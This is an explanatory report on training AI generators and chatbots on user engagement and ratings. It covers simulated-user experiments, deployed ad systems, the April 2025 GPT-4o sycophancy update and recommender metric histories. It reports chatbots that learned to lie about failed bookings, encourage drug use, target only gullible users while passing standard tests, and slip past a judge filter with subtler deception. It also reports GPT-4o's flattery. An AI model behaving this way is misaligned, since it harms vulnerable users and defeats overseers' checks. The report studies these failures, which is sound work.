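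More powerful training methods might produce more deception, and El and Zou suggest testing some. One such method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which favours outputs that beat their group's average, as in the earlier example with four tram clips. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a related experiment in which 50 steps of GRPO produced no statistically clear change in behaviour. Fifty steps is a short run, so this neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result.

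El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks. Computing power is little obstacle, since training one of the small models on one task took an hour or two on a single graphics processor.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

An earlier experiment used stronger training and found much more serious harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training, on simulated ratings. In most settings, a second copy of the same model played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10.

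The researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then used an algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make the replies in the first group more probable and those in the second less probable. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped improving. This procedure is much closer to reinforcement learning proper than El and Zou's single pass.

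| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip or event | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the error or discourage the booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
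| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme opinions |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well, apart from some of its advice on risks and its tendency to agree about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one case, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether she could sell medicine from work and replace it after a win. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid detection. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

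The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, though they never told the chatbot to lie or manipulate. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise assumed how susceptible the simulated readers were in their polarisation study. Williams and colleagues admit that some of their settings are unrealistic. For instance, the booking system always fails, and people who try the risky activity always enjoy it. Surprisingly, random variation in a well-behaved model's replies was enough for training to find the harmful strategies and overcome the safety training.

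### Aiming at 2 per cent of users

Few people seeking help with an addiction would reward a chatbot for encouraging the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed audience, in which some users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded responsible advice. The chatbot could see notes that described users in the first group as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and users in the second as independent.

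Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while advising everyone else properly. A small group can strongly influence this kind of training because only the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations are used. If all the conversations were ranked together and the top sixteenth became positive examples, 2 per cent of users could supply nearly a third of those examples.

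The chatbot learned to exploit users even when the notes did not describe them as gullible. In one version, half of the users rewarded encouragement, and the only clue was a favourite colour, red for those users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to exploit the red group even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted it to be careful. In another version, the notes and opening messages gave no clue, so the chatbot had to judge from the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75 per cent of the users who rewarded it and 20 per cent of those who did not.

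A personalised feed could have the same problem. A generator trained on engagement and given viewing histories could make alarming health clips only for the anxious viewers who watch them to the end. The average clip would still look harmless. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training. For the chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of users, these tests showed no difference from the original.

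The harmful strategies in these experiments earned rewards within one or two exchanges, so the results do not demonstrate the slow shaping of tastes described earlier. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. They think better algorithms would make manipulation more effective over longer periods, but they did not test this.

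They also had one trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. In response to a man who was considering methamphetamine to get through his shifts, it wrote that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", then recommended the drug. Given the same message from a man with more independent traits, it urged him not to relapse. The written reasons usually appealed to the user's own good. They may not be what produced the reply, and the researchers obtained them with what they call a very extreme prompt, so the difference between the two replies is better evidence than either explanation.

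### Safety data and filters

Developers who train on user ratings would probably add safeguards. Williams and colleagues first mixed established safety datasets, which are designed to teach a chatbot to prefer harmless replies, into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training material. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on them might have concluded that the safeguard worked.

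A likely reason is that the safety data and the ratings trained different behaviors. The chatbot could learn to refuse the sort of request found in safety datasets and still encourage a user whose notes suggested he would reward it.

The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to filter out harmful conversations before they could serve as positive examples. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale on which they removed any conversation scoring above 2. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case.

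In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed many of these replies, even though it could see the failed booking and its instructions stated that hiding an error from the user was deceptive.

A hypothetical example shows how a filter can do this. Suppose high-rated conversations contain equal numbers of lies and subtle discouragements, and a judge catches 90 per cent of the lies but only 30 per cent of the discouragements. Seven discouragements then remain for every lie. The training data is cleaner, but most of the harmful behaviour the chatbot can still learn from it is the kind the judge tends to miss.

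The weak judge was only part of the problem. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, yet the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones. These results don't rule out better safeguards, because Williams and colleagues rewarded high ratings throughout and did not test alternatives such as a reward that depended on whether the booking had gone through. Such a reward would address the cause of the problem, but it requires a fact that the company can verify, and for most entertainment there is none.

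### How closely simulated audiences match real ones

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* offers the most relevant comparison with media audiences. It trained a simulator on the records of a Chinese short-video platform. Given a user's last 150 videos and responses, the simulator predicted whether the user would like the next video with 67.7 per cent accuracy. Without this training, the underlying language model reached 60.3 per cent and a model almost 30 times larger reached 63.2 per cent. A general model given a short biography has much less information, so El and Zou's personas are probably a rough substitute for real users.

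The simulator was better at ranking than at predicting exact ratings. On Amazon film reviews, its predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones, but it got the exact number of stars right only about a third of the time. A correlation that strong can be enough to train a useful recommender. But the study did not test the result on live users, and its measure of long-term engagement came from the simulator itself.

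Studies outside media find errors in simulated users that are hard to correct. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with Americans working with an AI agent on set tasks. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of real ones. On tasks where it succeeded with 60 per cent of simulated users, it succeeded with 39 per cent of real ones. Because the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it.

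A simulation can even get the direction of an effect wrong. People tend to disclose more about themselves when a service gives them explicit control over their data, but in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), some simulated users disclosed less. The study concludes that simulations are useful for suggesting what might go wrong, but not accurate enough to estimate how large an effect will be. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) reports that a language model tends to choose a button whose words resemble those of the task, so its choices predict what the designer intended better than they predict what users do.

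There is also evidence in favour of simulation. El and Zou cite a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4's predictions of the effects in 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. Researchers are also improving the simulators by training them to write replies that a judge cannot distinguish from a particular real user's (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*). However, the judge is another language model, and a simulator can sound like someone without making the same choices.

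Accuracy on ordinary material is also not enough for training. A simulated audience acts as a reward model, and Gao and colleagues showed that optimising against a reward model can eventually make the results worse. A generator may discover phrases that GPT-4o-mini scores highly but people don't like, and El and Zou warn that a simulated audience may favour text in its own style. Their human check suggests that little of this had happened after one light round of training, but it is little evidence about a generator optimised against the same simulator for months.

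Real audiences might be harder to fool. El and Zou's simulated readers chose between two posts without seeing the article, so they could not check a death toll, whereas real readers may know the story or see a correction in the comments. A real buyer who receives a case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review. The simulated users also could not scroll past both posts or leave the platform, so the training could not account for the loss of users that might restrain a real company.

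Other differences could make real audiences more vulnerable. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night may respond to flattery much more strongly than a simulated film character choosing between two paragraphs. Real platforms can also train for longer and know much more about each user. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval led language models to mislead the people evaluating their answers, so the problem also occurs with human judges.

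The two experiments are therefore stronger evidence of how models learn than of how audiences behave. When ratings reward harmful replies, ordinary training can teach a model to produce them despite earlier safety training, and to produce them only for the users who reward them. El and Zou's results also suggest, less securely, that training a model only to be chosen by a simulated audience can increase exaggeration and populist language. Neither experiment shows how many real people reward such content, or how strongly. Estimating that requires responses from real users. Companies have already used such responses to train generators, including Meta's advertising model and a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

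## Deployed systems that train generators on clicks and ratings

Advertising is a convenient place to train a generator on real responses. Advertisers already test several versions of an ad, platforms record who clicks on each, and the clicks arrive quickly. An ad also has a clearer purpose than a comedy clip.

Meta uses a language model to suggest new wordings for the text advertisers write for Facebook ads. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of one ad. Meta's delivery software then favours the versions that perform best. The first model, released in November 2023, was a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to imitate curated ads. Its successor, AdLlama, was trained on click data (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

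### How AdLlama learned from clicks

An ad's click-through rate depends on its picture, product and audience as well as its wording. To isolate the wording, Meta's researchers used ads that advertisers had run with several human-written texts and everything else unchanged. They paired up texts that had each had at least 2,000 showings and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as the better. About 7 million of these pairs trained a reward model that gives any text a score, using the formula

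chance that text A beats text B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Two texts with equal scores have an even chance of winning, and a text that leads by 1 has a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded winners as closely as possible. The researchers also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

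The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57 per cent of new pairs, not much better than chance. Some of its apparent errors are errors in the labels. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0 and 3.2 per cent and each is shown 2,000 times, the weaker one will get more clicks about a third of the time. The delivery software also doesn't distribute versions at random, so two texts may have reached different kinds of people.

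The researchers then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train the language model to maximise

average score − β × KL(new model, original model) − α × length

The first penalty is the usual one for drifting from the original model. The second counters a tendency to write overlong ads, and α sets its strength. Even with both penalties, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain number of training steps, while the score could still be raised. This is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured.

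Jiang and colleagues chose which saved version of the model to release by monitoring training with a second reward model, trained on different data, and asking people to compare a small number of texts. The second reward model can detect text that exploits the first one's mistakes, but it was also trained on clicks, so it can't detect text that earns clicks and then disappoints readers.

### What the Facebook test measured

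From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model. The click-through rate was about 3.3 per cent with AdLlama and 3.1 per cent with the imitation model, a relative increase of 6.7 per cent (p = 0.03).

The size of the effect is uncertain. The published standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 13 per cent. Comparing the two groups without adjusting for the advertisers' past performance and other characteristics gives 3.44 per cent against 3.04 per cent, a rise of 13 per cent.

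The figures cover all new ads these advertisers made to prompt an action such as a purchase, whether or not the ads used the model's suggestions. Only about a quarter of the advertisers had made an ad with the earlier model in the months before the test, so the effect on ads that contain AdLlama's wording may be larger than the average effect.

However, advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions, though no more ads. Extra versions give the delivery software more to choose from, so they may explain part of the gain, though probably a small part. If the versions' click-through rates had a standard deviation equal to 10 per cent of their average, going from four versions to five would raise the best one's rate by only about 1.3 per cent.

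AdLlama is a mild case of training a generator on engagement. It learned in a single round from old records of human-written ads, and clicks on its own ads did not feed back into training. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding that feedback, which would let the model try new kinds of wording and learn from the results. Advertisers also have to choose a suggested text before it can run. Their review screens out gibberish but protects less well against exaggeration, because advertisers want clicks too.

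Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, note that clicks also stand in for the real goal, which is usually purchases or other conversions that are too rare to give a steady signal. Their results don't include purchases, so it is unknown whether the extra visitors bought anything. They also don't report whether the texts became less accurate, which El and Zou checked in their simulated sales task.

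### Kuaishou's generated video ads

AdLlama rewrites a short text for an advertiser to approve. *Recommendation as Generation*, published in June 2026, describes a system that makes whole video ads to suit particular viewers' interests. The system runs in the advertising business of Kuaishou, a Chinese company whose short-video platform has more than 400 million daily users.

An encoder first translates existing videos into numeric codes. Some describe a video's content, such as products and topics, and the rest describe its style, rhythm and atmosphere. A recommender then reads a user's profile and history and predicts the codes of a video the user would respond to. In the published example, the user is a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in baby care and good-value shopping.

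Kuaishou's system passes the predicted codes to a second model, whereas an ordinary generative recommender would use them to look up an existing video. The second model combines the codes with product information and writes a shot-by-shot script. It learned from scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for existing videos.

Three video agents, all the same language model with different instructions, then carry out the script. One plans the pictures, another handles speech and music, and the last adds subtitles, transitions and prompts to buy. They use separate video and audio generators to produce the material, and can revise it at most twice.

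The agents take about three minutes, while predicting the viewer's codes takes about a tenth of a second. Viewers scrolling through a feed won't wait that long for a video, so the system makes videos in advance and stores them in a cache. If the cache holds a video with the right content and style, the viewer gets it immediately. If only the content matches, she gets that video and the system queues the missing style. If neither matches, she gets the closest video available and the system queues a better one.

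A viewer therefore never sees an ad made on the spot for her alone. One video can serve many people with similar predicted interests, which spreads the cost of making it. Kuaishou does not report how often viewers get an exact match, so it is hard to tell how personal the ads are in practice.

### A reward with minimum standards

Reinforcement learning trains the recommender, the script-writing model and the agents. For the agents, the reward for each candidate is

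reward = user feedback − λ₁ × shortfall in interest match − λ₂ × shortfall in quality

User feedback, the main objective, combines real and predicted responses. Interest match measures how closely the script and the video fit the predicted codes. Quality covers the pictures, the effects and how well the sound fits. The shortfall in interest match or quality is zero once that score reaches its minimum, so when both scores do, only user feedback counts. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ adjust automatically to the size of the shortfalls.

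The agents' minimum score is 1.1 standard deviations above the average score before reinforcement learning. If the earlier scores followed a normal distribution, about one video in seven would have reached it. The script-writing model and the recommender have lower minimums for interest match and none for quality.

This resembles one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, holding steady whatever the main objective leaves out. But it protects only the qualities someone has chosen to score, and none of Kuaishou's scores measures whether an ad is true or whether the viewer is glad to have seen it. A good interest match doesn't show either of these, because the recommender learns the codes from behaviour such as clicks and watch time.

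Quality itself means something different in an ad. When Kuaishou's researchers evaluated the finished videos, they had other language models award points for hooks such as suspense or an appeal to a problem the viewer has. In the earlier example of a clip divided between substance and hooks, those points would have gone to the hooks, which have no value in that example.

### Where Kuaishou's extra revenue came from

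Kuaishou compared several versions of the system in live A/B tests, with its older ranking system and its generative recommender as baselines.

| Version | Ad revenue compared with older ranking system | Ad revenue compared with generative recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Generative recommender | +3.53% | – |
| With better codes | +4.46% | +0.90% |
| With better codes, generated videos and reward training | +5.46% | +1.87% |

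Only part of the 1.87 per cent revenue gain that *Recommendation as Generation* attributes to generating personalised videos can have come from generating them. In the middle row, separating content codes from style codes raised revenue by 0.90 per cent while the system was still choosing existing videos, which leaves about one percentage point for everything the full system added.

Engagement training may account for only part of that gain. The full system added the script-writing model, the agents and the reward training at once. The reward training also changed the recommender, so some of the gain could come from better predictions of viewers' interests. The offline tests of separate parts of the reward all included user feedback, so they don't measure its contribution.

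The researchers also do not report confidence intervals, the length of the tests or the number of users in them. A one-point gain could easily be real on a platform of this size, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

Ad revenue is the only live outcome Kuaishou reports. It gives no figures for watch time, return visits, complaints, ads hidden by viewers, purchases or satisfaction. Revenue might rise because the ads are more useful to viewers, because they are harder to ignore, or because advertisers bid more.

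A blind comparison by 20 judges, including engineers, product managers and advertising clients, does not fill this gap. The judges preferred the agents' videos 52.9 per cent of the time and those from a simpler automated process 34.4 per cent of the time. They did not compare generated ads with human-made ones.

### TikTok ads and a second opinion on quality

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tested the effect of reward training separately. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for making video ads. A language model that can also interpret images and video first picks from more than a dozen strategies, such as changing the music, remixing existing clips or generating new footage, and then writes a detailed plan. Other software, including ByteDance's generator Seedance 2.0 and its editing program CapCut, makes the video.

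This is also engagement-trained generation, but only the planning model is trained on responses. Seedance is not changed, and the video generators that Kuaishou's agents use don't seem to be either. Some of the plans imitate the storylines of top-performing ads, much as Olivia Moore copied her own hits by hand.

ByteDance also collected cleaner data than Meta had in its old records. It set aside some advertising traffic and showed 12 versions of each ad at random. For each ad, it then paired the versions with the highest and lowest click-through rates for training, counting only versions shown at least 1,000 times.

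Showing versions at random removes the problem of different audiences, but measured click-through rates still vary by chance. If 12 versions all have the same true click-through rate of 3 per cent and each is shown 1,000 times, the highest measured rate will typically be about 3.9 per cent and the lowest about 2.1 per cent. The reward model trained on ByteDance's pairs picked the winner about 61 per cent of the time.

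Because an ad can win clicks through clickbait, ByteDance added a second reward model for quality. The company's advertising experts wrote standards for things such as logic, style and consistency with the product. Three annotators then compared each pair of videos, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all three agreed.

The quality model agreed with the annotators on 69.5 per cent of new pairs, but it picked the version with more clicks only 53.3 per cent of the time. This suggests that the experts' standards and clicks are only weakly related, although errors in the model and random variation in the click data would make any link look weaker than it is. The standards also come from people who make advertisements, so they do not measure value to the audience.

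The researchers trained the planner with each reward alone and with both together. For each version, the table shows how often the two reward models rated its ads above those from the planner before reward training. Fifty per cent means no change.

| Reward used in training | Preferred by click model | Preferred by quality model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
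| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Training on clicks alone barely improved the ads by the experts' standards. Adding the quality reward lowered performance on clicks by half a point and raised quality by about four points, a tradeoff much like the one near the peak in the hooks example. The win rates may be too high because the models that judged the ads also supplied the training rewards.

The live test is better evidence. Ads from the planner trained on both rewards had a click-through rate 2.72 per cent higher than ads from the planner before reward training. They also produced 2.63 per cent more conversions per click. If the planner had learned to attract people with empty promises, conversions per click should have fallen, so this result gives some support to training on clicks, at least alongside a check on quality. The test did not measure whether buyers regretted their purchases.

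Bu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they ran the test in the reserved traffic, outside TikTok's normal ranking process. Reward training also brought a smaller improvement than the switch from the older production process to the new planner, which had already raised click-through by 3.48 per cent before the planner learned from any responses.

### A small experiment with Bluesky posts

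Ads have to sell a particular product, which limits what a generator can do to win clicks. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a very small language model (half a billion parameters) on a looser task, writing posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky.

The developers scored existing posts by giving nine points for each repost, four for each reply and one for each like, then subtracting the author's usual score. A generated post earned a high reward if it resembled a post that had scored well. The system was only a prototype of engagement-trained generation. Its reward model did little more than measure similarity, and the developers had not yet tested the generated posts on real readers.

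The experiment is most useful for showing what can go wrong. In the first training run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. After 100 steps, all eight posts in each batch were identical, containing only the article's title and a link. Identical posts can't beat the batch's average score, so the training algorithm had no signal for changing the model, which kept writing the same post.

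Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for posts that were too alike, and the model began repeating phrases within a single post. They penalised that as well, and the combined penalties outweighed the rewards. The model then started copying its own instructions, which were among the most familiar text from its training. Their fixes included reducing the penalties and rewording the prompts.

The trained model used more hashtags and emojis and finished its sentences more reliably, but six test prompts are too few to show that it improved. One post described GPT-4o mini as even more powerful than its predecessor, although OpenAI had designed it as a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o. The developers praised the post's formatting, and the reward would not have penalised the mistake.

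### What selection achieves without training

Google's thumbnail system, described in *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives some idea of how much a platform can gain by testing variants without training a generator.

The system raised "satisfied" click-through by 1.72 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.67 to 1.76) compared with a default frame from the middle of the video. Google's "satisfied" measures take into account long viewing and positive responses such as likes and saves. A thumbnail that attracts clicks from people who leave immediately should therefore score badly, though a video that people find hard to stop watching could still score well.

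Choosing frames at random reduced satisfied click-through by 0.86 per cent, so the gain came from learning what viewers responded to, not from variety. Google also tried using an improved visual-quality model to choose one fixed frame for each video, but this raised every measure by less than 0.1 per cent. Live responses were much more useful than that model's predictions, which is a reason for caution about training a generator against predictions.

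Training generators on responses has not produced dramatically larger gains than this. AdLlama's 6.7 per cent gain is uncertain, and ByteDance's reward training raised click-through by 2.72 per cent. The comparison is rough because the companies used different measures and starting points, but neither gain comes close to the large improvement Karpathy expected from optimising the media directly.

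Karpathy's prediction could still be right. Meta trained for one round on old data, and ByteDance and Kuaishou trained models that plan videos, apparently leaving the video generators unchanged. All three companies' systems had to advertise a given product. None of them both makes entertainment and learns from watch time over many rounds, which would be closer to what Karpathy had in mind.

### Chai's companion chatbots

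Chatbots offer more room to raise engagement, because each reply can prolong the conversation. Chai Research, which runs a social chatbot platform, reported much larger gains than those from the advertising systems. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour. The chatbot then generated sample replies, and the software rejected those that the reward model scored low.

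"Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users" (2023) describes a chatbot on the Chai platform that ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. A reward model trained on user interactions scored the chatbot's candidate replies, and the system rejected those with low scores. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 per cent and raised user retention by more than 30 per cent.

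Users' behaviour trained the reward model but not the chatbot, so this is closest to ranking AI-made media. Gao and colleagues found that choosing the best of many samples can also overoptimise a reward model, so the practical difference from retraining the chatbot can be small. But selection is easier to undo, because switching off the reward model restores the original chatbot, whereas a retrained chatbot keeps what it has learned.

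The 70 per cent increase could have come from removing bad replies rather than from manipulation. GPT-J was a general text model and probably produced many dull or confused replies, and removing those would both lengthen conversations and please users. The rise in retention fits this explanation, since in Kleinberg and colleagues' model people don't come back more often to something that has only become harder to stop using. But higher retention could also reflect dependence rather than enjoyment, and the figures describe an early system, not what Chai does today.

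### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

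OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape how its models behave. It adds that, in this update, OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison found this account thin but welcomed the longer one that followed, comparing it to a good report on a technical outage (Willison, 2025).

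According to the longer account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a reward signal based on users' ratings, and the changes weakened the influence of OpenAI's primary reward signal.

An invented example shows how this could produce flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a fifth of the total weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they have half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though the honest reply still scores higher on the primary signal.

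Ratings differ from most engagement data because users give them deliberately. But users can rate a reply as soon as they have read it, while praise is still pleasant and before bad advice has had consequences. OpenAI still had good reason to use ratings because, as the company pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company had told testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in A/B tests liked it, which persuaded the company to go ahead. An A/B test that measures the same immediate approval as the training reward can't reveal this kind of failure.

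This is strong evidence that the problem can reach a widely used product, and it resembles what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because the explanation is OpenAI's own, written within days of the withdrawal, and doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users control more of ChatGPT's behaviour. Long-term satisfaction takes much longer to measure than a thumbs-up, which is also a difficulty for the similar goal that Altman set for Sora five months later. Users' complaints exposed ChatGPT's flattery within days, probably because flattery is easy to recognise and so many people were using the same model. A generator that treated only a few susceptible users badly, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment did, would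 attract far fewer complaints.

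## Company records and court cases on recommender metrics

OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model three days after release. Companies that run recommender systems have had similar problems for much longer, and their records describe several occasions when they replaced a measure that was no longer useful to them. Those systems select existing items. A generator trained on the same measure would inherit its faults, but the effects could be much larger or smaller.

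*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects much of the public evidence. It grew out of a one-day workshop for 18 people from large platforms, universities and a research institute. Some participants knew of experiments that companies have never published, which makes the review valuable but means outsiders can't check many of its claims. The published evidence is selective too. Companies mostly write papers about changes that worked, employees leak documents that trouble them, and lawyers choose exhibits that help their side.

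### YouTube: from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos to maximise clicks. People click before seeing any of the video, so this measure favours appealing titles and thumbnails whether or not they describe the video accurately. In 2016 the YouTube engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin wrote that ranking by click-through rate often promoted deceptive videos that viewers did not finish.

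YouTube's new measure combined clicks with watch time. Suppose two videos each appear 100 times. The first gets ten clicks, but its viewers leave after a minute. The second gets five clicks, and its viewers stay for four minutes. The second video has half the clicks but twice the total watch time. Covington and his co-authors described a system that learned from clicks weighted in proportion to how long the viewer then watched.

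YouTube's Cristos Goodrow wrote in 2021 that clicks fell at first but retention later rose. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite his account, give no figures for either change, and the account is the company's own, written nine years afterwards.

Watch time is also flawed, because people can spend an hour on videos they wouldn't choose again. YouTube later lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

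Facebook saw the reverse when it gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait and pages crammed with advertisements. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Tests that short would probably have favoured keeping the trashy videos and dropping the clickbait penalties. A company can therefore drift towards worse content through decisions that each looked right on the data it had. Daily updates to a generator would make this drift even harder to notice.

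### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would encourage "meaningful social interactions". The feed had previously focused on posts each user would find relevant, which Facebook judged largely by predicted engagement. Zuckerberg argued that passively watching videos might be worse for people than talking to friends, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Leaked documents that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 suggested that Facebook also made the change because employees had noticed users interacting less.

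The new measure still counted engagement, but it gave more weight to kinds that took more effort. According to the Journal, a like earned one point, a reaction such as the angry face earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. A post with 100 likes therefore scored lower than one with four long, angry replies.

Facebook's own measurements showed little benefit to users. In a 2018 test, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. Later measurements of satisfaction with the feed found effects that were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

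If those groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so a large effect on the average user is unlikely. But the comparison could not detect harm from publishers writing angrier posts, because both groups would have seen them.

The evidence of a problem is stronger for the most widely seen posts. In a 2020 internal analysis of the 1 or 2 per cent of posts with the greatest reach, users were more likely than average to judge the posts "bad for the world" and less likely to judge them "good for the world".

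This doesn't show that the 2018 change caused the problem, because BuzzFeed had already found a great deal of misinformation among the most engaging posts about the 2016 American election. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, accused the Journal of cherry-picking leaked material and misrepresenting the company's motives. The complaint about selection is partly fair, because the documents came largely from one former employee, Frances Haugen, and staff who are assigned to study harm write mostly about harm. But in 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought these signals worked well for politics.

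### Kuaishou: scoring what happens after the click

Push notifications invite users to click, so training a system on clicks alone rewards exaggeration. *HGenPush* describes a system that chooses which existing videos Kuaishou advertises in its notifications, and reports that training it on clicks alone led to clickbait. The developers kept the click training and added a reward based on what users did in the app after clicking. Each video watched in that session starts with a score of zero, which changes according to these rules.

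| What the user did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Watched long enough to count as a valid play, opened the creator's profile or lingered in the comments | +2 |
| Liked, followed, shared or commented | +1 |
| Left quickly | −2 |
| Marked the video as disliked | −5 |
| Reported the video | −10 |

The algorithm favours videos that beat the average for their session, as in the earlier example with four tram clips. A score of 2 can therefore help a video in a session with a low average and hurt it in one with a high average.

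In a live test, adding this reward to the click-only system raised the video completion rate by 0.90 per cent, likes by 0.75 per cent and shares by 7.57 per cent. The reward counts likes and shares, so those gains show that the training worked, but not that users were more satisfied.

The number of daily active users is a more independent check. Compared with Kuaishou's older system, the notification model raised that number by 0.126 per cent without the new reward and by 0.153 per cent with it. Click-through also rose slightly, so the company didn't have to give up clicks to rely on them less.

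The developers had also tried giving more weight to clicks that led to longer viewing, much as YouTube did. They preferred the session reward because the watch-time version was much worse at predicting which video a user would choose. The chosen video appeared among its top 100 candidates 33.9 per cent of the time, down from 39.6. But this test apparently scored the model on videos that people had clicked, and the developers were trying to find a better measure than clicks.

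Their new score could drift towards favouring videos that provoke argument, as Facebook's points could. A video that someone watches and comments on scores 3, while one they enjoy just as much but don't comment on scores 2. Even if one viewer in 20 reported the first video and the other 19 commented on it, its average score would still be above 2 before the comparison within sessions.

### Asking people what they thought

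Surveys can measure things that behaviour doesn't reveal. Platforms ask a small random sample of users about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time. They then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and use the predictions in ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already did this.

Predictions of survey answers can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If survey scores followed a normal distribution, picking the best of 100 videos with such a model would improve the average score by about half a standard deviation, compared with 2.5 standard deviations for perfect predictions.

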